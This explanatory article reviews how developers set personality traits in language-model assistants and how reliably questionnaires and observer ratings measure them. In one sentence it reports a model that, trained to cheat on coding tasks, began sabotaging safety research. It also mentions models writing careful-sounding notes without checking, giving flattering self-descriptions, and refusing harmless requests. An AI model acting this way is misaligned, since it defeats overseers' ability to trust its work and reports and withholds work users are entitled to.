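# Setting personality traits in AI models for particular uses: how dependable it is and how to test it

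## What a designed trait is and what it means to rely on one

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and companies now build them into products for particular jobs, such as answering customers' questions or checking documents. Many developers try to give such a product a lasting character that suits its job, much as an employer might look for a careful bookkeeper or an inventive copywriter. They describe this character in terms borrowed from personality psychology, especially "trait". A designed trait is a tendency that a developer deliberately gives a model so that it behaves in a certain way across many situations and over time. The word describes a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything.

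### Traits in people

*Personality Traits*, a chapter by Edward Diener and Richard Lucas in Noba's online psychology textbook, gives three criteria a habit must meet to count as a trait. First, it is somewhat consistent across situations, so someone talkative at home tends to be talkative at work too. Second, it stays fairly stable over the years. Third, people differ in it, so walking on two feet is not a trait, because nearly everyone does it. Traits come in degrees, and most people score near the middle.

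The Big Five, the standard description of human personality, began with words from the dictionary. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected the English words that describe people, almost 18,000 at first, on the theory that any important difference between people will have a word for it. Psychologists then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups descriptions that tend to apply to the same people, to find a small number of dimensions behind those words. The most widely accepted number is five, and the dimensions are mostly independent, so you can predict little about a person's other four scores from one.

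| Trait | Someone high in it | Someone low in it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | is curious, and enjoys seeing new kinds of haircut | has narrow interests and is down-to-earth |
| Conscientiousness | never turns up late for a date | acts on the spur of the moment without a plan |
| Extraversion | is the life of the party | would sooner stay in and read |
| Agreeableness | forgives easily, and may be gullible | asserts their own rights quickly, even rudely |
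| Neuroticism | worries constantly about little things | shrugs off small annoyances |

Each of the five traits consists of narrower tendencies, which psychologists call facets. One common list for conscientiousness is competence, order, dutifulness, striving for achievement, self-discipline and deliberation. People who have one of these often have the others, though not always.

Employers care about conscientiousness because conscientious people tend to do good work in a very wide range of jobs. Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones pooled more than a hundred years of research on 175 work-related variables and found that no other personality trait predicts success at work as well overall, according to the University of Minnesota's *Conscientiousness is top personality predictor of positive career and work-related outcomes*. Conscientiousness is most valuable for job performance when people pursue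 conventional goals through persistence in a predictable setting.

Openness matters more in some jobs than in others. *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa* reports that Wilmot and Ones estimated its correlation with performance in professional jobs at 0.20, compared with 0.14 for conscientiousness. Both correlations are small, since 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The specifics "really depend on the job", Wilmot said in the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs*.

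There are two reasons to be cautious about these findings. First, Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of such data in the research on hiring and concluded that the published link between conscientiousness and performance is about 30% too strong, mainly because small effects tend not to reach the journals. Second, the psychologists Zell and Lesick caution in PsyPost's *synthesis of over 50 meta analyses examines link between big five personality* that the research is correlational. Personality may cause performance, performance may change personality, or something else, such as social background, may account for both.

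An employer choosing among applicants can tolerate that uncertainty, because the trait only has to go along with good work to be a useful sign of it. But a developer who sets a trait in a model needs the trait to produce the good work.

### Two assistants

A hospital might use a language model to check medication orders. The assistant compares each order with the patient's record, looks for wrong doses, allergies and harmful drug interactions, and either passes the order or holds it with a note for the pharmacist. Its developers want it to be conscientious, which means checking the four-hundredth order of the night as thoroughly as the first and holding a doubtful order even when a tired doctor presses for approval. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", in which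 a model understands the task but still gets it wrong.

By contrast, the developers of an assistant for novelists want it to be open, meaning curious, imaginative and willing to follow an odd idea. A dull suggestion wastes only a few seconds of a novelist's time. She would also complain if the assistant offered the same plot twist every time, whereas the hospital wants the same order to get the same verdict each time.

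### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model gets its behaviour in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer trains it to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, including books, news, code and forum arguments. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a story or a forum argument well requires some grasp of what the people in it want and how they talk. A pretrained model can therefore continue a text in the manner of many different characters, both careful and careless.

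In post-training, the developer trains the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that this stage mostly selects and refines one character from those the model has already learned. If they are right, training on a single behaviour can shift others, because the model learns what sort of character would behave that way. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same theory, gives an example in which researchers trained a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks and it also began to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's researchers are confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but they are less sure that it explains everything, or that it will still hold as post-training gets longer and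 more intensive.

After training, what the model writes depends on the text it is given. That text usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see, followed by the conversation. OpenAI's 2025 edition ranks instructions by source, with the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the product, then those of the user. An instruction from the hospital's developers to hold every doubtful order should therefore outrank a doctor's request to approve one.

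Guidelines on matters such as tone rank below all of these, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has in effect lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants tone and style to adapt in this way, but truthfulness to change only on explicit instruction. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 and dropped most of its style rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the remaining rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. This matters for trait design because a tone or style that nobody has explicitly requested may change with context.

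The company that trains the model controls all of these points. The hospital's developers, who probably buy access to a finished model, can write the system prompt, and some suppliers also let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. If they can run the model on their own machines, they can also steer it by altering its internal activity while it writes.

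### The chain behind the claim

Suppose the hospital's developers say that their assistant is conscientious and will therefore catch dosing errors. Their claim depends on six assumptions, and any one of them can be false even if the other five are true.

1. The job calls for a certain behaviour. The developers may have misread the job. If the pharmacists already ignore half the warnings on their screens because there are so many, an assistant that adds more will do harm however careful it is.
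2. A trait stands for that behaviour. Conscientiousness includes both dutifulness and deliberation, and when a senior doctor insists on an unusual dose, the first might mean deferring and the second might mean holding the order. Facets come apart in people too. In a meta-analysis described in *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive Validity*, orderliness went with worse performance among managers and better performance among skilled and semiskilled workers.
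3. An intervention sets the trait. OpenAI gives several reasons why its own models miss their targets. No training can cover every situation, for instance, and a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently somewhere new. The hospital's assistant might learn to write careful-sounding notes without learning to check.
4. A test shows the trait. The test may pick up something else, such as how well the model can describe a careful worker.
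5. The behaviour follows in the task. Gregory Serapio-García, who helped develop a personality test for language models, warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot "can tell you that it's very agreeable, but behave aggressively" in real tasks with the same prompts.
6. The behaviour lasts. An assistant that checks well at the start of a shift may slacken as the conversation grows, or change when the supplier replaces the model underneath it.

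Developers who are moderately confident in each of the six links should be much less confident in the whole claim. If they are 90% sure of each link, and the links fail independently, they should be only about 53% sure of it (0.9⁶).

Instead of training a model to be conscientious, the developers could write down the behaviour they want, then train and test for that. For a narrow job with a complete list of rules, that may well be the better plan. For other jobs, the argument for traits is that the list is never complete. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. A general tendency to be careful is one way to get that judgment. But the trait is hardest to check in those situations, where it would be most useful, because nobody can write a test in advance for a situation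 nobody has thought of.

### Reliability, validity and dependability

In ordinary speech, a reliable assistant is one you can count on. Psychologists also use "reliable" to describe tests, and the two uses are easy to mix up. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) defines reliability as the "consistency and dependability of a test's measurements", so even "dependability" here describes the scores rather than the assistant.

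It helps to distinguish reliability, validity and dependability. A test's reliability is how closely its scores agree across items, repetitions and raters. Cronbach's alpha is a common statistic for the agreement among items. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular reading or use of a score. A trait's dependability is how consistently the intended behaviour appears under the conditions of real use.

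A small invented example shows how far apart these can be. The Mini-IPIP is a personality inventory, that is, a questionnaire whose answers add up to trait scores. It has twenty items, four of them for conscientiousness, and the Noba chapter prints it in full. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how accurately each statement describes them. Two of the four statements are about getting chores done right away and liking order. The other two, about forgetting to put things back and making a mess, point the opposite way, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6 before adding up:

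score = chores + (6 − forgetting) + order + (6 − mess)

The hospital's developers give the questionnaire to two versions of their assistant. Both answer 5, 1, 5 and 1, which scores 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20, the highest possible. The developers repeat the test a hundred times and get 20 every time. Then they send each version 200 medication orders containing 20 planted dosing errors. One version catches 19 of the errors and the other catches 8.

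The scores are as steady as they could be, but they can't help the hospital choose between the two versions, because the good checker and the bad one score the same. The 20 may still show that both versions describe themselves as tidy, but it doesn't show how well either one checks, which is what the hospital needs to know. The inventory's statements should have raised doubt, since the assistant has no chores and owns nothing to put back. Whether an inventory measures the same thing in the same way in people and in models is a separate question, which psychologists call measurement invariance.

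The opposite mismatch can also occur. An assistant might score 12 on questions about tidiness one day and 17 the next, yet still catch nearly every dosing error, so its carefulness would be dependable even though its questionnaire scores were unreliable.

To be dependable, a designed trait must also meet a higher standard than psychologists usually apply to traits in people. People's traits describe their average behaviour over many occasions much better than they predict what someone will do on one of them, but a patient's safety depends on how the assistant handles each order. Suppose the hospital handles 2,000 orders a night and one in a hundred contains a serious error. An assistant that catches 95% of those 20 errors misses one a night on average. For the novelists' assistant, one dull suggestion in twenty would be an excellent record. The 95% also holds only for conditions like those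 in which the developers measured it. If they used neatly typed orders and complete records, they do not know what happens with a misspelt drug name, a record that is missing its allergy section, or a doctor who has already asked twice.

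## Giving human personality questionnaires to a model

Researchers who want to describe a model's personality usually give it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. This takes little effort, nearly always produces a score, and lets researchers compare the model's results with people's. But researchers disagree about whether the score means the same thing for a model as for a person. This matters to developers because a questionnaire score is the easiest evidence they can offer that they have set a trait.

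Serapio-García and colleagues did an unusually detailed study of 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The newest model tested was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so all 18 are well behind the models of December 2026.

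### From a statement to a score

Their procedure had six steps.

1. The researchers took one item from the inventory, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative".
2. They wrote an instruction around it. The prompt opened with a short biography, for example of someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, and told the model to respond in a way that matched it.
3. They added an answer scale, for example from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate".
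4. They read off the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so with the PaLM models the researchers compared the probabilities of the five permitted answers and took the likeliest. With the other models they used software that blocked every output except a permitted answer.
5. They turned round the answers to reverse-keyed items, which describe someone low in the trait, just as the scorer does on the Mini-IPIP.
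6. They averaged the answers to all the items for each trait. Their main inventory, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items, 60 for each of the Big Five.

Each item went to the model in a fresh prompt, so no answer could influence the next.

Small scoring decisions can change the result. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, recorded a 3 whenever GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did not give a permitted answer. This is reasonable for occasional lapses, but a model that declined every question about its feelings would score exactly in the middle of the scale for neuroticism.

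Reverse-keyed items are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything. On the four conscientiousness items of the Mini-IPIP, two of which are reverse-keyed, an assistant that answers 5 every time scores 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12, the midpoint between the lowest possible score of 4 and the highest of 20. Its total therefore looks normal rather than high. To notice that the assistant agreed with everything, someone has to look at the regular and reverse-keyed items separately.

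In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models. Five of them, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and TildeOpen-30b, returned the same number for all 300 items.

### Cronbach's alpha

An average over many items makes sense only if the items go together. Cronbach's alpha is the usual check:

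alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and each variance measures how much respondents differ on one item or on the total. Suppose a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1, and the total has a variance of 10. Then alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. If the items were uncorrelated, the total would have a variance of 4 and alpha would be 0. If they were perfectly correlated, the total would have a variance of 16 and alpha would be 1.

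Serapio-García and colleagues treated an alpha below 0.50 as unacceptable, 0.70 as acceptable and 0.90 as excellent. They also required two related statistics to reach 0.70, because alpha has known weaknesses. For example, it rises with the number of items. If the items have the same variance, a 60-item scale has an alpha of 0.87 even when the average correlation between items is only 0.1.

### Who the respondents are

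The formula for alpha needs respondents who differ from one another, and psychologists get them by recruiting people. A developer who gives one model the same prompt repeatedly, with all randomness switched off, gets the same answers every time, so every variance is zero and alpha can't be calculated. Adding randomness may not help much. Sühr and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and still got too little variation to analyse.

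Studies differ in what they count as a respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the answer scale to create 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. Meyer and colleagues counted each of their 56 models as one respondent. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) put every item to each model 30 times but weighted the answers so that each model counted once, because 30 runs of one model are not 30 independent respondents.

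A high alpha across biographies means that the model plays its characters coherently, so that a character who rates high on one conscientiousness item also rates high on the others. A high alpha across models means that the models differ from each other in a coherent way. Neither figure measures how steady a single assistant is under a single system prompt, which is what the hospital's developers need to know. To find that out, they would have to repeat and reword the items for their own assistant and look at the spread of its answers.

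The biographies also contribute to the result. Most list hobbies, jobs and relatives, but one includes "People notice how organized I am" and another describes someone who likes to blame others for their own faults. A model that applies such a hint to 60 items will raise alpha, which takes real skill, but that skill is closer to acting than to having a character.

### What the 18 models scored

After testing reliability, the researchers tested three kinds of validity. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree, so they also gave each model the 44-item Big Five Inventory and looked for correlations of at least 0.60 between matching traits. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees much less with tests of other traits. They required the matching correlations to exceed the non-matching ones by at least 0.40 on average. Criterion validity means that the scores correlate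 with the same outside measures as they do in people.

The table gives some of the results. "Base" models have had only pretraining, while "tuned" models have also been trained to follow instructions. The number before the B is how many billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has.

| Model | Training | Alpha, lowest and highest of the five traits | Correlation between matching traits | Gap over non-matching traits |
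|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | tuned | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | tuned | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 or 0.82 | 0.39 or 0.42 |
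| Mistral 7B Instruct | tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for Llama 2-Chat 70B, and whether the model's gap is above or below the 0.40 cut-off depends on which set is right.

Training mattered most, as all six base models failed the convergent and discriminant checks, whatever their size. Among the tuned models, larger ones generally did better. A weaker model's results could vary by trait. In the smallest Flan-PaLM, the two neuroticism scores correlated above 0.80, but the two openness scores correlated below 0.40. A developer who used that model for the novelists' assistant could have got a different openness result from each questionnaire.

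GPT-3.5 Turbo's reliability was good or excellent on every trait, but its scores on different traits correlated too strongly to pass the discriminant check. A developer who looked only at alpha, which measures reliability, would have missed this.

To test criterion validity, the researchers gave the models 11 more scales, covering moods, aggression, values and creativity. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. In Flan-PaLM 540B, these correlations were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. Openness correlated with the models' ratings of their own creativity at 0.59 to 0.84 in the larger tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models. Tuned models again did better than base ones, but size predicted performance less reliably. For instance, Llama 2-Chat 7B showed a stronger link between conscientiousness and valuing achievement than the larger Llama 2-Chat models did.

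These criteria are weaker evidence than they sound, because both scores in every correlation come from questionnaires the model filled in. A model that has learned from its training text that conscientious people value achievement can reproduce that correlation in its answers even if it does not behave conscientiously. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this problem and also compared the scores with social media posts that four of the models wrote when prompted to show particular traits.

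They also note that the scores improved as the models' reading comprehension and reasoning did. Their explanation is that the abilities behind good instruction-following also help a model imitate human traits. If so, the questionnaires partly measured how well each model understood them.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of just over a million people. They calculated each respondent's "agree bias", which is the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items after reverse-scoring. It should be about zero for someone who answers by content, and the human average was close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than 89% of people's, though the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 it was 1.5, on a scale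 that spans four points. A model with a bias this large agrees to some extent both that it is extraverted and that it is introverted.

Meyer and colleagues found the same kind of problem in newer models and worked out how much of the difference between models it explains. They write an answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is their bias towards one end of the scale. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. So the trait moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. A worrier agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool". A yes-sayer agrees with both.

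Using both ordinary and reverse-keyed items makes it possible to separate the trait from the bias toward agreeing. Suppose the hospital's assistant averages 4.6 on ordinary conscientiousness items and 3.0 on reverse-keyed ones, before the reverse-keyed scores are flipped. Adding half the difference to the midpoint gives a trait estimate of 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. Subtracting the midpoint from the average of the two scores gives a bias of 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. The developers would report a conscientiousness of 4.6 if they used only the ordinary items, and 3.0 if they used only the reverse-keyed ones.

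Among 20,993 people, averages on the two kinds of item correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.82), as expected if people answer by content. Among the 56 models, they correlated positively (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among people.

These percentages are shares, so even a small bias would take a large share if the models hardly differed in the trait itself. The models did cluster near the midpoint of each trait, but for many of them the bias was also large in absolute terms. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 that the researchers tested in spring 2026, did better than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median on conscientiousness but was about double it on openness, so the result should worry developers of a creative assistant more than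 developers of a careful one.

Bias alone can also produce a high alpha. Suppose four items are keyed in the same direction, and respondents have no trait differences but vary in their tendency to say yes. If yes-saying contributes half of each item's variance of 1 and noise contributes the other half, the total has a variance of 10 and alpha is 0.80, as in the earlier example. If two of the items are instead reverse-keyed, the two pairs correlate negatively after reverse-scoring, the variance of the total falls to 2, and alpha becomes 4/3 × (1 − 4/2) = −1.33.

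Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On scales with a balance of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the items barely correlated and some alphas were negative. The correlation between a scale's share of reverse-keyed items and its internal consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Tasks in which the model chose between gambles showed the same pattern, because some models favoured an option because of its label or position.

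Serapio-García and colleagues probably got alphas above 0.95, even though the IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, because they compared personas within one model. If a model agrees a little too readily whichever persona it plays, the excess is the same for all 1,250 personas, so it adds nothing to the differences between them and alpha can't reveal it. Between models the excess varies, and it can outweigh all other differences. These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, who studied the situation a developer faces when choosing between two models.

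Nobody has a good explanation for the bias. Sühr and colleagues suspected that human raters had rewarded models during training for agreeing with them. But Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, which a general habit of pleasing the user wouldn't produce.

### Whether the items measure the same thing

Using alpha also means assuming that all the items on a scale reflect one trait, which psychologists test separately with confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which trait and sets all other links to zero. The researcher then calculates the correlations between items that this plan would produce and compares them with the correlations in the real answers. One common measure of the match, the comparative fit index, should be at least 0.95.

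Sühr and colleagues gave models the BFI-2, a 60-item personality inventory, along with short persona descriptions, and collected 100 completed questionnaires for each model and set-up. Internal consistency (alpha) was acceptable, at 0.70 to 0.94 depending on the model and set-up, but the answers fit the full five-trait structure poorly. The fit index was at best 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. When the researchers looked for groupings without assuming a structure, none of the models produced the five clean blocks of items found in people's answers.

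Human answers to a similar inventory don't fit the five-trait plan perfectly either, scoring only 0.71. When the researchers fitted one trait at a time, GPT-4 (0.78) scored almost the same as people (0.79). Dividing each trait into its three facets, which follows the psychology behind the inventory more closely, raised people's fit to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55.

Fitting one group well is only the first condition for comparing two groups. The full requirement is measurement invariance: people and models with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of giving each answer. For one item, psychologists often write

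answer = α + λ × trait + noise

where λ, the loading, is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and α, the intercept, is the starting level of the answer (no relation to Cronbach's alpha). They then check for invariance in stages. The same items should belong to the same traits in both groups, then the loadings should match, and then the intercepts.

The intercepts matter whenever someone compares averages. A nurse and an assistant could be equally careful and still get different scores. Suppose the nurse gives a 3 to the statements about forgetting to put things back and making a mess, while the assistant, which has nothing to put back, gives both a 1. The assistant's Mini-IPIP score would then be four points higher on those two answers alone, out of a possible range of 16.

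Sühr and colleagues did not compare loadings or intercepts because the models' answers did not fit the factor structure the questionnaire assumes. Without that fit, there is no basis for saying, for example, that GPT-4 is more conscientious than the average person.

Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, argued that factor analysis was unsuitable for their data, partly because they had reused the same 50 biographies many times, and unnecessary if the scores passed the other checks. They ran one anyway as an exploratory exercise. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the items grouped with the trait they were supposed to measure, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The better models were therefore closer to the human pattern but did not match it. Sühr and colleagues allow that the longer inventory or the PaLM models might explain why the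 other team's results were better than their own.

### Flattering answers and familiar questions

Balanced items detect a respondent who agrees with everything, but not one who answers in a flattering way. The flattering respondent rates liking order 5 and making a mess 1, just as a conscientious person would, so Meyer and colleagues' equation counts the flattery as part of the trait and not as bias.

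There are signs that models give socially desirable answers. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher than the base versions on the four traits that people generally admire, and lower on neuroticism. In the Flan-PaLM family, the typical agreeableness score on the shorter inventory rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 as the models grew, but scores on the longer inventory moved much less. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues as evidence that this tendency grows with a model's capability. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports fairly stable profiles, which alignment training seems to have shaped towards socially desirable behaviour.

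A high score is hard to interpret because companies train their assistants to be pleasant and careful. The score could accurately describe the result of that training, or the training could have changed little beyond how the model describes itself. More questionnaire items of the same sort can't settle which, since the model would give the same answers in either case.

Models may also have seen the questions in training. Psychologists publish many inventories in full, along with the scoring keys, and models are trained on public text. A model trained on a test and discussions of it could give coherent answers from memory. That would raise alpha and the agreement between inventories even if the model's behaviour showed no corresponding tendency.

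The evidence on this point is indirect. Meyer and colleagues found that models' profiles were less stable on risk questionnaires and tasks, where the average bias was 0.51, than on personality inventories, where it was 0.30. They suggest that the training data may contain more about personality tests. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a study that tested whether models can follow what someone else believes. GPT-4's accuracy on one problem fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Developers can run a similar check on an inventory by writing new items with the same meaning and seeing whether the score changes.

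### Should anyone use human tests on models?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against using human personality questionnaires to measure a model's personality. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died. They argue that psychologists calibrated each personality inventory on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and that the links between items and traits may not hold outside it. The trait itself may not carry over either, because psychologists derived the Big Five from the ways people differ, and models may differ in other ways.

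They also object that studies of this kind can rarely produce a negative result, because the researcher reports a human-like personality if a model's averages resemble people's and an unusual personality if they don't. A model can also easily score close to human averages. On one Big Five inventory, those averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66, and a model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced scale gets 3. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to build tests for AI from scratch, starting by asking which traits models have.

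Others reply that whether a test carries over to models should be checked case by case, and that some models pass. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o met the standards that Serapio-García and colleagues set for reliability and for convergent and discriminant validity, and they did well on most of the external criteria. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García argues that making rules for AI is pointless "if you don’t know what you’re measuring or enforcing", and presents the method as a way to find that out.

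Some of these findings disagree only because they address different claims. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ask whether Big Five inventories describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether the answers reflect the same underlying factors as in people. Meyer and colleagues' evidence on differences between models is mostly negative. The 2023 results on underlying factors for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are also negative, though those models are old and GPT-4o came closer. The strongest positive results are instead about how consistently a large tuned model can portray many different people. That ability matters to a developer who plans to set a trait by describing a character in the prompt, but it does not establish what the model is like without an assigned character.

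Lin takes a middle position, arguing that the evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Someone who uses a model to sort survey responses only has to show that it sorts them accurately. Someone who claims that a model has a stable tendency needs much more, including scores that stay steady when questions are repeated or reworded, a sensible internal structure, and agreement with other measures. Anyone who compares a model's average with people's must first establish measurement invariance, including equal intercepts or their equivalent for five-point scales. Comparing two versions of a model may also require it.

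The hospital's developers want to know which of two versions of their assistant is more conscientious. Testing for invariance is hard for them because it needs many respondents for each version, and each version counts as only one. They could create more by adding biographies to the prompt, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, but they would then be testing an assistant told to play, for example, an animal-shelter worker. The assistant that checks medication orders at night has no such instruction.

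## Tests built for machines and ratings by outside observers

Some researchers have drawn up new lists of traits for machines, rewritten the questions, and asked people or other models to do the rating, instead of trying to make human personality inventories fit.

### New traits for chatbots

Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, kept three of the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and added humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability (how useful and easy to deal with a system is). They left out neuroticism and openness because experts in an earlier study had thought them less relevant to chatbots, though openness could matter in an assistant for novelists.

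Users, rather than the model, fill in the researchers' questionnaire. The researchers wrote 127 statements, asked four specialists in human-computer interaction to review them, and kept 90. Most describe behaviour, such as "The system hardly varies its tone", whereas earlier chatbot questionnaires used adjectives like "robotic". A bad score therefore gives a developer some idea of what to change.

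The researchers tried the questionnaire in three experiments with 395 German-speaking people. In the first, 172 people asked a GPT-4o chatbot for film recommendations, and the researchers varied how humorous it was. In the second, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot that was more or less willing to help with a parcel return. In the third, 135 people judged whether emails were phishing attempts, with help from a GPT-4o-mini chatbot that was more or less robotic. For comparison, each experiment included a version of the chatbot with no personality instructions.

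Agreeableness carried over best from people to chatbots. Users' ratings of compassion, respect and trust grouped together in both the film and the phishing experiments. Conscientiousness formed a factor only in the film experiment, and honesty only in the phishing one. Extraversion never formed a factor. The researchers think this is because chatbots rarely start a conversation and users don't want a chatbot with its own agenda. They also found a factor they had not planned for, a combination of manipulation and control that they called Machiavellianism. The parcel experiment had too few people to produce stable factors.

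The 41-item short version of the questionnaire keeps only the traits that appeared in both the film and the phishing experiments: agreeableness, humour, artificiality, service orientation (earlier called serviceability) and Machiavellianism. The hospital's developers would need the 69-item version to measure conscientiousness.

In the phishing experiment, the same people also rated the chatbot on the BFI-2-S, a 30-item short form of the BFI-2. Alpha was 0.25 for extraversion, 0.42 for agreeableness and neuroticism, 0.46 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for openness, and the items did not group into recognisable traits. The new questionnaire's alphas ran from 0.74 to 0.93. The comparison favours the new questionnaire, though 0.25 is very low even allowing for that. The researchers dropped the new questionnaire's badly fitting items and then calculated alpha on the rest, using the same data,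 but they scored the BFI-2-S in its published form, with only six items per trait.

Personality affected users' satisfaction mainly when it was unpleasant. Satisfaction averaged 2.77 with the sarcastic film adviser, 3.51 with the good-natured, humorous one and 3.68 with the plain version, which had no instructions. In the parcel experiment, people's willingness to recommend the chatbot averaged 2.14 out of 10 for the unhelpful version, 8.21 for the plain version and 9.31 for the most helpful one. Only the unhelpful version differed significantly from the others, probably because GPT-4o already came across as very helpful. Users noticed when the phishing adviser was robotic, but this had no measurable effect on how they rated the experience or whether they trusted its advice.

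### Traits derived from models' own answers

Contreras started from behaviour that AI researchers already knew to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering users and hedging, and assumed no human traits. Contreras wrote 240 statements about such behaviour, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The statements avoid feelings, and also words like "always" and "never", which tend to make every model answer alike. The 25 models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest in spring 2026, though newer models have since overtaken them.

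Factor analysis of the answers produced five traits, measured by 100 of the statements. Nearly the same five appeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the data. Removing any one company's models also left the traits mostly unchanged, though verbosity changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models.

Contreras then checked whether the models behaved as they had described themselves. Each of the 25 models responded five times to each of 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 replies on the five traits. Three LLM judges (language models used to rate another model's output) rated all 2,500. The table shows how closely the models' self-descriptions, the human ratings and the LLM judges' ratings agreed.

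| Trait | What a high score describes | Alpha | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts, gives structure, engages | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays within the request, withholds judgment | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
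| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

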